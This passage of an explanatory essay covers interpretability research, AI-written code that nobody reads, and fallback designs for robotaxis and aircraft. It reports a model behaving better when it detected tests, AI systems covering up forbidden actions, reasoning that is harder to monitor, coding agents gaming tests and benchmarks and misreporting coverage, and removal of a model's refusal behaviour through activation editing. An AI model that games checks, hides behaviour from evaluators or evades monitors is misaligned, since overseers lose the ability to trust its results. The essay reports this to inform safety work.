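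Even so, the labels would let researchers search a network for neurons that respond to signs that the model is being tested, much as a reader of JavaScript can search a long program for the line that sends money abroad. AI agents can do this quickly. The labels would be more like an index than a set of rules. They would help people find out why a model did something, but people would still need an experiment to learn what it will do next.

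### Dead salmon

Méloux and colleagues took their title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. If each of 1,000 comparisons has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an average of 50 will be false alarms.

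A network whose stored numbers are still random is like the salmon, because it has not learned anything. Méloux and colleagues gave a random version of the language model BERT 300 sentences from film reviews and found activations that seemed to track whether a review was favourable. A simple classifier trained on the activations also predicted this better than chance. "Wonderful" and "dreadful" produce different activations even in a random network, so a classifier can learn to tell them apart even though the network itself does not use the difference.

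They admit that a standard statistical correction would remove the coincidences in this example, but other cases are more worrying. Saliency maps, like those that highlighted the letters on the COVID X-rays, can still look plausible after researchers randomise the network. Sparse autoencoders have also found apparently meaningful concepts in random language models. Sensible-looking results are therefore not enough to show that these methods have revealed what a network learned.

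The obvious safeguard is to apply the same method to a randomised copy of the network and check whether the trained one gives clearly better results. Tigges and colleagues ran a related check, comparing their neurons with random combinations of neurons. But Méloux and colleagues think this is a weak test, because several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well. Large networks also often have backup routes. If a researcher switches off the part that does a job, another part may take over, leading the researcher to conclude wrongly that the original part was unimportant.

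The account of modular addition stands up well to these criticisms. A random network can't add, and no backup took over when the researchers removed the waves. But that network performed only one task and had little room for a backup. Méloux and colleagues recommend judging an explanation by whether it helps people predict and control the system, and stating in advance which questions it is supposed to answer. This standard is demanding for a description of a whole language model, but reasonable for a claim about why the model refuses certain requests.

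### The laboratories change course

In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave much the same reason as Bau for wanting to see inside AI systems. He said companies don't use them in many high-stakes settings because nobody can fully set limits on their behaviour, and a few mistakes could do great harm. He thought interpretability could make people much better at saying what kinds of mistake were possible. Complete understanding of a model's mechanism would be the surest way to do this, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind both worked towards it for years.

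Both have since turned to narrower problems. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues. The team was disappointed by how little progress anyone had made towards reverse-engineering whole networks. Most existing methods also struggled with large models acting over many steps and writing long chains of reasoning, the behaviour that now mattered most. Nanda told Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the most ambitious version of the project was probably dead. The team did not think everyone should abandon it, but thought it should be judged by its results on practical tasks, like any other approach.

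Their own research had given them a reason to be wary. They had expected a classifier built from the readable concepts in a sparse autoencoder to perform better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but for the most part it didn't. Bau's argument requires only that people can foresee what readable systems will do, not that those systems perform better on new cases. But the result gives some reason to doubt that making a system readable will also make it reliable.

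*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* takes its favourite example of useful work from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. This result was misleading, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Researchers identified a pattern in its activations associated with being tested and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%. The paper notes that the researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of the model, and that their simple method worked better than sparse autoencoders.

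This is directly relevant to systems shaped to pass tests. As with Volkswagen's diesel cars, repeating the same tests would only have produced the same misleading score. "This model behaves better when it detects a test" is an understandable rule that gives people a reason not to rely on the score, but they can't use it to predict what the model will do in any particular situation outside a test. The 8% isn't a measurement of real use either, since subtracting the pattern may have had other effects, as the DeepMind team acknowledges.

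A claim about refusals has led to better predictions. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed that a single pattern of activations controls whether a chat model refuses a harmful request. If so, removing the pattern should make the model comply, even with requests that the researchers had not used to find it. This worked on the 13 openly available models they tried. Anyone who can edit such a model's internal numbers can therefore easily stop it from refusing, however reliably it refused before, and a normal safety test would miss this. A company deciding whether to publish a model can use that rule without knowing what the rest of the network does.

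Anthropic followed DeepMind on December 3, 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) explains that the team previously aimed mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now prioritizes work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what was happening inside the systems at the time. Another is that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming less dependable for catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

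Lindsey therefore wants monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Such a monitor could be extremely useful without giving anyone an understandable rule. A detector trained on examples of deception may learn to recognise deception, or only something else the examples happened to have in common, as the X-ray networks learned to recognise letters. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it openly writes that it should lie. The detector would do very well on a test made up of such cases but miss models that lie more carefully. Before people rely on a detector to raise an alarm in a new situation, they need to know what it responds to, and they can find out only by predicting what will set it off and checking.

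## Can people answer for code that nobody has read?

Researchers have to search for the rules inside a neural network, whereas coding agents write ordinary programs whose rules any programmer could read. But agents write so much code that people often don't read it, so software can run for months on instructions nobody understands.

### The fractal page

*Vibe Coding* (2025) describes how Bau used AI to work on a web page he had first posted in 2009. The page draws the Mandelbrot set, a pattern people explore by zooming in to ever finer detail, and the last version he wrote without AI had 780 lines. When he began using AI, he pasted in small pieces of code and made all the key decisions himself. Then, in late 2025, he resolved to stop looking at the code in detail and let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, make its own choices. He wanted to know what it means "to cede cognitive control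 to an AI".

After several hundred changes, the page had more than 13,600 lines and worked far better. When Bau zoomed in by a factor of 10^15, his own version was still badly pixelated after 30 minutes, because JavaScript's standard numbers have only about 15 digits. The new version took one minute. It calculated a few points very precisely on the main processor. The graphics chip, which is hundreds of times faster but keeps only about seven digits, then calculated how nearby points differed from them. The agent wrote nine variants of this method for different zoom levels and computers.

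Bau drew two rules from the experience. The first was to automate the tests. Without them, the agent would work for five minutes and return broken code, and Bau had to find out what was wrong. Once the agent had written a good test, it could check its own attempts and keep going for 30 minutes. The second rule was to test the tests, because the agent kept finding bad solutions that passed them. Bau ended up with hundreds of tests, along with tools for finding the gaps in them.

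One of these tools measured coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests had run. The agent's first version of the tool reported 100%. Bau didn't believe this figure, and it was wrong. He told the agent to find the mistake, but the agent gave up whenever the work got difficult, on the grounds that coverage was already 100%.

Even if coverage had truly been 100%, the code could still have been wrong. A program that treats every fourth year as a leap year can fit on one line. Testing it with the year 2024 runs that line, so coverage is complete, but the program still wrongly treats 2100 as a leap year.

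Once the tools worked, Bau started reading the code again. The tools let him skip the routine 99% and concentrate on "the 1% most interesting code", such as odd cases that might need changing. Taken literally, that is about 136 lines. He also made one pass over the code to remove confusing parts and near-duplicates, which tests don't catch.

Relying on thousands of barely read lines mostly refines Bau's 2017 position, though it may look like a retreat. He had asked only that someone understand some of the rules, and he knew exactly what the page was supposed to draw. For each point c, the program starts at 0 and repeatedly squares the number and adds c. If c is 1, the numbers go 0, 1, 2, 5, 26 and grow without limit. If c is −1, they alternate between 0 and −1 forever. The point's colour depends on whether the numbers grow without limit and how soon this becomes clear. Anyone who knows this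 rule can check a picture without reading any of the 13,600 lines. Bau also presented his two rules as a way to keep people "informed enough to remain in control", which was his concern in 2017 too.

Tools now determine which code he reads, and the agent built those tools. He questioned the coverage report because its figure of 100% was absurd, but he might not have questioned 93%.

Bau's tests also had a large gap. A reader commented that the page showed only a black screen in several browsers on his PC, and Bau replied that he had been testing on a Mac and hadn't tried a PC. The failure hardly matters for a fractal viewer, but another reader asked what would happen if such code controlled a pacemaker.

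### Programmers who stopped reading

By 2026 professional programmers were having the same argument about software that other people depend on. Simon Willison had long distinguished "vibe coding", in which nobody looks at the code, from careful professional work with agents. He thought vibe coding was fine for a personal tool but grossly irresponsible for anything that could hurt others. But in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) admitted that he no longer reviewed every line of even his production code.

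Willison compares using Claude Code's unread code to using an image-resizing service from another team. An engineer reads the documentation, uses the service, and opens its code only if something goes wrong. But Claude Code, unlike a human team, has no reputation to protect. Willison also worries that every success makes him more likely to trust the agent at the wrong moment.

He also can no longer judge a project by how much care it shows. A hundred saved changes, good documentation and thorough tests used to mean that somebody had worked hard on it, but he can now produce all of that in half an hour. He would rather know that someone has used the software every day for two weeks. That is a sensible test, but two weeks is a short record. By Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, someone who knows only that the software has run for two weeks without failing would give it a 50% chance of running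 for two more.

In July 2026, Robert C. Martin, who wrote a well-known book on writing readable code, posted that his strategy was "to not read any of the code written by my agents", because only then could he benefit from their speed. Instead, he surrounded them with tests and other constraints, which he said gave him very high confidence in the results. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) quotes the post and adds that Martin has since "walked back on his harness use".

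Martin's constraints included mutation testing, in which a tool puts small errors into a program to check whether the tests fail. This is a version of Bau's second rule. In the leap-year program, the tool might change the 4 to a 5, and a test of 2024 would then fail. But the tool can't alter a rule about centuries that nobody wrote. Seemann makes a similar point about tests in general, that the most common mistake is failing to think of a necessary test.

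Addy Osmani used to advise people to review every line of generated code. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) asks only that every change get some kind of review and that a person take responsibility for the decision to release it. He thinks how much code a team can leave unread depends on how hard it is to check that code and to undo a failure that the checks miss. He helps build an AI coding tool and says he isn't neutral.

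People already leave a lot of code unread. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 changes that agents proposed to popular open-source projects. Of these, 84% had either no recorded review or reviews only by other agents, though some maintainers may have looked without leaving a comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI projects, people other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. For developers running fleets of agents, the rate was below 30%. These developers' rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before these agents were in use, so the agents explain only part of the gap.

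Like Bau, some developers let AI direct their attention. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% said they used it to decide which parts of a change to focus on.

Whether all this is reckless depends on why people read code. They read it to find faults, to be able to repair and change it, and to be able to answer for it.

### Finding faults

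He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the program. It took ten months to get close to the target. Human reviewers couldn't keep up, and the share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Applied to the average developer's monthly output, those percentages give roughly these numbers:

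| Changes per developer per month | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 8 | 9 |
| A person approved without comment | 11 | 21 |
| No person reviewed | 2 | 14 |
| Total | 21 | 44 |

People commented on about as many changes as before, and nearly all the growth in the number of changes came from ones they approved without comment or never reviewed. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

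If this had let many more serious faults through, the company would be expected to have undone a larger share of its changes, but the share fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But people only undo a change if they notice something wrong with it, and He and colleagues say they can't rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. The company's experience also doesn't show that tests alone would have been enough, because it partly replaced human review with automated AI review, which rose from about 19% of changes to 84%.

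In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) found that 3.68% of agents' accepted changes needed a fix within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes, though the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.4. The data come from the first half of 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs back to the changes that caused them and found a significant difference between agents and people in only one quarter of the period it covered.

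These studies compare agents with people. None of them has people read half of a set of similar agent-written changes and then counts the faults in each half, which would show whether human review reduces faults.

There is plenty of evidence that people miss faults when they read code. Osmani cites a 2013 Microsoft study in which developers gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code, but only 14% of 570 review comments were about defects. He also cites an estimate by Anthropic, which sells an automated reviewer, that using it on every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. He notes that most of those bugs had got past careful people looking at the change. Rašić (2026), in *We're all bad at writing software*, says that anyone who reads 2,000 lines of code in an afternoon is almost guaranteed to miss something. He trusts neither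 AI nor human programmers, and credits good software to practices such as thorough testing.

Rašić was responding partly to the case of ParticleDB, a database that its makers, Orkes, built "for and with AI", according to Jepsen, an organisation that tests databases. Its home page advertised "Full ACID", a set of guarantees about handling data safely, and said the database was "formally proven". *ParticleDB 1.1.4* (Kingsbury, 2026) reports 96 problems, including lost data, deleted tables that came back in distorted forms, and text that turned into numbers. Most appeared with one server, one user and no other faults. No formal specification was available during the testing, so it was unclear what had been proved.

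Kingsbury doesn't say how much of the code Orkes's engineers had read, so we can't tell whether unread code was to blame. The case is better evidence for testing by outsiders. Orkes paid for Jepsen's tests, fixed most of the problems during testing, and says it has since fixed the rest.

Outsiders help because they don't share the makers' misunderstandings. Metadata's *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (2026) explains that checking works through redundancy. If one person writes the specification and another writes the code, a mistake by either will usually show up as a disagreement. If an AI system derives the code from the specification, the two will nearly always agree, even when the specification is wrong. The same applies when an agent writes both a program and its tests. If the program treats every fourth year as a leap year, the tests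 will probably treat 2100 as one too.

Reading code still catches some faults that tests miss. The computer scientist Ion Stoica described an agent that had to build a fast key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. Metadata's *HPTS 2026 (Day 1)* (2026) recounts that one version was six times faster than any before it. The speed test generated its values with a formula, and the agent had used that formula to write a program that stored nothing and recalculated each value when asked. Anyone who opened the code to see where it kept the data would quickly have found that it kept none.

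Tests and automated review can replace most of the reading people do to find ordinary faults, at least where a failure is easy to notice and undo. They are a poor replacement where a fault could stay hidden or do permanent harm, as in code that moves money or deletes records.

### Repairing and changing the program

Programmers used to learn how their code worked by writing it. Martian Software's *AI-Written Code Is Still Your Code. Are You OK With That?* points out that they rarely had to count the effort of understanding it separately. Now an agent can write the code, and anyone who wants to understand it has to do extra work.

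Experiments suggest that many people can't answer for code they wrote with AI. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students wrote programs with or without AI. Immediately afterwards, 48% of those who had used AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 85% of those who hadn't. At a later test, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. Someone who can't remember any of a program probably couldn't repair it without rereading it, though remembering a line doesn't mean they can predict what the program will do.

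*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an Anthropic study of professional software engineers learning to use an unfamiliar library. Those with AI help scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and weren't significantly faster. Engineers who stayed engaged with the problem while using the AI tended to keep what they learned, and those who delegated the work tended not to. But they chose how to use it, so the delegators may have been less interested to begin with. Another experiment in the same review found that AI access raised people's later unaided scores, especially when they had asked it to explain concepts. The loss seems to come from letting the AI do the thinking, which people also do when they stop reading the code.

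Perhaps this matters less if agents can do the repairs. In 2025, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that when an agent's accepted changes were fixed, the same agent made 69.6% of the fixes and people made 27.4%. The agents' share may well be higher now. Naur thought a program died when the team that understood it broke up, but he did not have to consider agents that could reread the whole program in minutes.

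Tests help with repairs by showing when a change has broken something that used to work, but they don't show where the fault is or whether the new design makes sense. Bau found that confusing code was misleading his agent as well, and he had to read the program to remove that code. A company that leaves all repairs to an agent needs a plan for faults the agent can't fix. When one occurs, the company's engineers may have gone a year without reading any of the code, and they will have to learn it during the emergency.

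Code reviews also spread knowledge around a team. Most of the comments in the Microsoft study were about things like teaching, sharing context and suggesting better approaches. A program that nobody has read could pass every test and still leave a new colleague with nobody to ask why it works the way it does.

### Answering for it

In *Coding is NOT solved*, Ewerlöf (2026) argues that a person has to be accountable for the code an AI system writes, because the system can't pay a fine or go to prison. Ewerlöf objects to leaving that code unread because "You cannot be responsible for what you don't understand."

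People can be legally liable for code that nobody has read, just as a restaurant owner can be liable for a meal she never tasted. A European Union directive that covers products sold after December 9, 2026 counts software as a product, so a company can owe compensation for injuries that a defective program causes, even if nobody was careless. The company can't avoid liability by showing that no employee had read the code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study that found that coding agents' terms of service consistently make the user legally responsible for what the agent writes. They also cite evidence that developers feel less ownership of code as agents become more autonomous, even though they can remain liable for it. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), open-source projects' policies generally allow AI help but require people to disclose it, stay involved and be accountable.

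Seemann imagines a developer telling a judge that the AI wrote the bug. The judge replies that the developer signed off on the release, and that a court can't send an AI to prison. Seemann notes that individual developers took the blame in Volkswagen's emissions scandal. But that case is a poor precedent for unread code, because James Liang, an engineer who went to prison in the United States, had admitted helping to design the software that cheated the tests. A developer who releases unread code may not know what it does, and a criminal court would usually have to ask whether the developer was reckless or negligent in not finding out.

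Ewerlöf is more convincing about what it takes to answer for something well. After an accident, people want to hear why releasing the software seemed reasonable and what will prevent another. To answer, the person in charge must know what the software was supposed to do, what the tests covered, how bad a failure could be and how to undo one. That requires understanding some rules about how the system behaves, which is roughly what Bau asked for, but it doesn't require having read every line. A head of engineering with thousands of developers could never read it all, even when people wrote all the code.

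Ewerlöf doesn't want people to read everything either. He accepts unread code in personal tools, prototypes and throwaway automation (and, more grimly, in cyberattacks, where the attacker puts others at risk). For other code, he thinks the effort should depend on how many people a failure would affect, whether it could spread, and how soon anyone would notice. Osmani would probably agree with most of that.

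Tests can give the responsible person evidence, but a person still has to decide how much risk is acceptable and take the blame. Naming that person doesn't achieve much by itself. In the company He and colleagues studied, the average developer's changes got about 21 silent approvals a month. Each approval records that someone agreed to the change, but not whether they understood it. Seemann expects people to take the risk, and compares them to drivers of self-driving Teslas in Denmark. The traffic authority there approved Tesla's system in June 2026 on condition that the person behind the wheel remains responsible. Someone who approves code without looking at it saves time now and will probably never have to face the consequences.

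That person's time might be better spent saying what they want. Metadata describes PICK, a tool from Brown University for when an AI system has produced several possible versions of a specification. PICK finds situations where the versions give different results and asks the user which result is right. For the automatic park gate, one version might exclude everything over 200 kilograms and another might exclude every motor vehicle except an ambulance. A tool like this could show the park keeper an ambulance and ask whether the gate should open. The keeper could answer without reading any code, and would then know one thing the gate is supposed to do before being asked to approve it.

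## What can a system do when it meets a case nobody tested?

Asking a park keeper about ambulances only settles what the gate should do about ambulances. Sooner or later something will arrive that nobody thought to ask about, and the gate will have to respond before anyone can rewrite the specification. Its designers can at least decide in advance what it should do in cases it wasn't designed to handle. For example, it could refuse to act, call a person, or hand over to a simpler program that people understand.

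### Operating conditions

The program that treats every fourth year as a leap year is right from 1901 to 2099. If its programmer makes it stop with an error message for any other year, the mistake becomes harmless. Those dates are then the program's operating conditions, the stated circumstances in which people have designed and approved it to work. They are like the precondition of a proof, except that the program checks them every time it runs.

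Someone who understood the rule could work out these dates. A tester who had tried all 199 years could also find them, by allowing only the years she had tried. But when a program has 10^301 possible inputs, nearly every input it receives will be new, so people can't limit it to the ones they have tested. They have to decide which new inputs are similar enough to the tested ones to allow.

Makers of driverless cars call these conditions the "operational design domain". It usually includes the area, the types of road and the weather. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) notes that the state's motor vehicle department publishes a description of the domain for each company with a permit. The authorities can also narrow the conditions. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that California regulators banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways in November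 2026 after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock.

A calendar program can stop when it meets a case outside its conditions, but a car in moving traffic needs a plan. The robotaxi company Cruise ranked its cars' faults on five levels, according to the reports it published on its 2023 accident (Cruise, 2024). With the mildest faults, a car could finish its shift, or at least its current trip. At level three it pulled over. At level four it slowed gradually while steering away from places like intersections, and at level five it stopped quickly in its lane. Engineers call the final stopped state a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the name overstates the safety of this state, because the industry's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

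Operating conditions cover only what somebody thought to list, and a strange case can satisfy all of them. The apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms would pass a check that allows one to four bedrooms and one to three bathrooms, because only the combination is odd.

### Asking when unsure

A system can also assess each case separately and call in a person when its confidence is too low. In papers published in 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines that recognise written characters, determined when a machine should do this.

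Suppose the park gate has a camera and a network that estimates whether it should open for each vehicle. A wrong decision costs 1 and calling the keeper costs 0.1. If the network's best answer has a probability p of being right, acting on it costs 1 − p on average. The gate should therefore call the keeper when

1 − p > 0.1, or p < 0.9.

If the network's confidence is 97%, acting has an expected loss of 0.03, so the gate should act. At 85%, the expected loss is 0.15, and the gate should ask. More generally, if an error has a loss of E and asking has a loss of A, the gate should ask when confidence is below 1 − A/E. When an error is a thousand times as bad as a question, the system should ask whenever confidence is below 99.9%.

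Asking selectively can save a lot. Suppose that of 1,000 vehicles, 900 are ordinary and the network is 99% sure about each, while 100 are unusual and it is 60% sure. If those probabilities are accurate and the keeper is always right, the average results are:

| Policy | Wrong decisions | Calls | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 49 | 0 | 49 |
| Always ask | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Ask below 90% | 9 | 100 | 19 |

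A keeper who is wrong 5% of the time makes each call cost 0.15 in effect, which lowers the threshold to 85%.

The rule depends on the network's probabilities being accurate. If the network assigns 95% probability to its answers on the unusual vehicles but is right only 60% of the time, it will never call the keeper, and the total cost will be 49 instead of the 14 its probabilities imply. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. This slightly overstates the problem because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains, the system needs to know only which side of the threshold it is on. Giving a probability of 99% when the correct figure is 93% does no harm, but giving a high probability to a wrong answer in an unfamiliar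 case does.

### Confident about the unfamiliar

Unfortunately, neural networks often give confident answers on strange inputs. Like the readable pneumonia model, many classifiers convert a total score into a probability. A total of 0.5 becomes 62%. If every number in the input is ten times as large as usual, a simple model that only multiplies and adds gets a total of 5, and the probability rises to 99.3%. A person would suspect a broken sensor, but the model treats this as ten times as much evidence. In 2019 Matthias Hein and colleagues proved that a common type of neural network also becomes nearly certain of its answer when almost any input is scaled up far enough.

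Engineers therefore often add a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu, Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a popular family of these detectors can't do this properly. Some measure the original classifier's uncertainty, and others measure how far the features it computes for an input are from those of its training examples. But a network trained to tell cats from dogs has learned only what distinguishes cats from dogs. It may confidently call an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane has features typical of dogs. It may also be very uncertain about a blurred photograph of an ordinary cat, because high uncertainty can mean that an input is hard to classify rather than unfamiliar.

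For example, a detector built from the features of the X-ray networks might flag a new style of lettering but miss a new disease.

Language models have a related difficulty declining questions they can't answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim, Chaudhuri et al., 2025) tested 20 models on questions that nobody could answer properly, for instance because they left out necessary information or rested on a false premise. Larger models were hardly better at declining. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average, even in mathematics and science. Careful instructions helped but didn't solve the problem.

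One cause is the way people score models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, observes that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. OpenAI illustrated this with two of its models on a set of factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. A small version of GPT-5 got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model scores higher on accuracy, but if wrong answers and refusals are penalized as they were for the gate, its total penalty over 100 questions would be about 75, compared with 31 for the newer one.

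Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model how sure it must be before answering and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the threshold is 90%, a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses nine. A model that is exactly 90% sure scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 points on average by answering. Below 90%, guessing loses points on average, so the model does better to say "I don't know", as Chow's rule prescribes.

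A model trained this way could become much better at declining the kinds of question its trainers include, but it might still be overconfident about others. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic found that language models could predict fairly well which questions they would get right, but their stated probabilities were less accurate on new kinds of task.

### A simple controller in reserve

Another approach, the Simplex arrangement, pairs a complex program that nobody can fully verify with a small, well-understood backup. A monitor switches control between them, so the complex program doesn't have to detect when it has reached its limits.

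The computer scientist Lui Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose a company has a fast sorting program that it can't prove correct, and a proven program that uses bubble sort, a simple but slow method that repeatedly swaps neighbours in the wrong order. The company lets the fast program rearrange the list, but a small verified program stops it from changing, adding or deleting any numbers. The small program then compares each number with the next, which takes only 999,999 comparisons for a million numbers. If the fast program is late or its list is out of order, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The final list is always right, whoever wrote the fast program, and Sha notes that the fast program could even be replaced by a person sorting by hand.

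Checking an aircraft is harder, because there may be no way to tell whether a particular movement of the controls is correct. Sha proposes checking whether the simple controller could still recover afterwards, which is easier. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated main controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747, which engineers had used for more than 25 years. The main controller is supposed to stay within limits the second can handle.

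*Certified Control* (2021) distinguishes the safe region, which excludes disasters such as collisions, from a smaller recovery region, from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. Suppose a neural network is driving a car at 20 metres a second (about 45 mph) towards a wall, and the simple controller does nothing except brake. If the brakes slow the car by 5 metres a second every second, the distance it needs to stop is

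v² / (2a) = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres.

A car 10 metres from the wall hasn't crashed yet but can no longer stop in time, so the monitor must switch to the brakes while at least 40 metres remain. It also needs a margin, because the car keeps moving between checks. If the monitor checks ten times a second and the network might be accelerating the car at 3 metres per second every second, the car could travel another 2 metres before the next check and then need 41.2 metres to stop. The monitor should therefore switch when the gap falls to about 43 metres. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this kind of margin as a common technique.

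For this to work, people need to understand the brakes, the monitor and a little physics, but not the network. They also need to know that the monitor and the simple controller will run correctly. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) warns that the guarantee fails if either one doesn't. "This car will start braking while it still has room to stop" is an understandable rule about the whole car, and it covers situations nobody has tested. Simplex thus comes close to what Bau asked for, at least for the properties people care about most.

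People may not even need to understand the simple controller. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced the proof about the fallback with checks made while the system runs, so people need to understand the checks instead. They proved that this arrangement was safe and used neural networks to prevent collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

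The hard part is choosing the region. On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 1 metre per second every second, and it would need 200 metres to stop. If the designers assume dry roads, the guarantee fails in winter. If they always assume ice, the simple controller will keep braking in ordinary traffic and the network will hardly ever drive. The choice is harder still when the obstacle can move, as a cyclist can and a wall can't. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies the idea to neural networks, says that engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each use.

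The arrangement suits problems like keeping fighter jets from hitting the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system whose fallback is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up. The terrain is stationary, and pulling up is nearly always right. On a city street, it is much less obvious which simple action is safe.

### The car that pulled over

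A car that has had a minor collision should usually get out of the way of traffic. Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors, programmed its cars to do this. On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, one of its cars did this while a woman was trapped underneath it.

A Nissan with a human driver had hit her at about 22 mph and thrown her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. The car started to brake a quarter of a second before it reached her, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it set off again, dragging her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

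The engineering firm Exponent, whose investigation Cruise published, found no faulty hardware and no software fault in the ordinary sense. The car chose its response partly according to where it had been hit. Here, a frontal collision would have led to an emergency stop, while a side collision led the car to pull over in the outermost lane. The woman was lying so low that the relevant laser sensors detected only her raised leg, and the car wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map showed the lane's edge in the wrong place, so it moved on to find a better place to stop.

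The designers had assumed that the car would correctly detect where it had been hit. The rule is easy to understand, and someone reading it might have asked what would happen if the car got the side wrong. But the rule relied on the same tracking that had just lost sight of the woman. Sha requires that faults in the complex part of a system can't corrupt the simple part. Cruise's pullover routine wasn't a Simplex controller, but it shows why that requirement matters, since a simple fallback is only as dependable as the information it acts on.

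A much cruder check finally stopped the car, which might otherwise have dragged the woman for up to 100 feet. The check measured only whether the car was moving as expected. Her legs made one wheel turn out of step with the others, and the car registered this as a fault and stopped. The wheel's movement turned out to be a better sign of trouble than the car's analysis of the collision.

Cruise also had remote staff who could see and hear what was happening. They connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Koopman thinks the car should have waited briefly for them. He can imagine why it didn't, since people had been criticising Cruise for cars that stopped and blocked the street.

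Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars. It said that a car with the new version would have stayed where it was, according to *ODI Resume* (2025), the document in which NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, closed its investigation. By then Cruise had stopped operating robotaxis.

### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

Stopping to wait for a person can also be dangerous. On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had prepared for this. Its cars treat a dark intersection as a four-way stop and sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day.

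There was little trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, and the remote workers fell behind. Cars that had requested confirmation waited for an answer, some of them at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., its 829 cars in the area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, although Waymo says that not all of these involved dark traffic lights. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

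*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a stopped Waymo car was in its way, and another Waymo car that blocked firefighters on their way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold.

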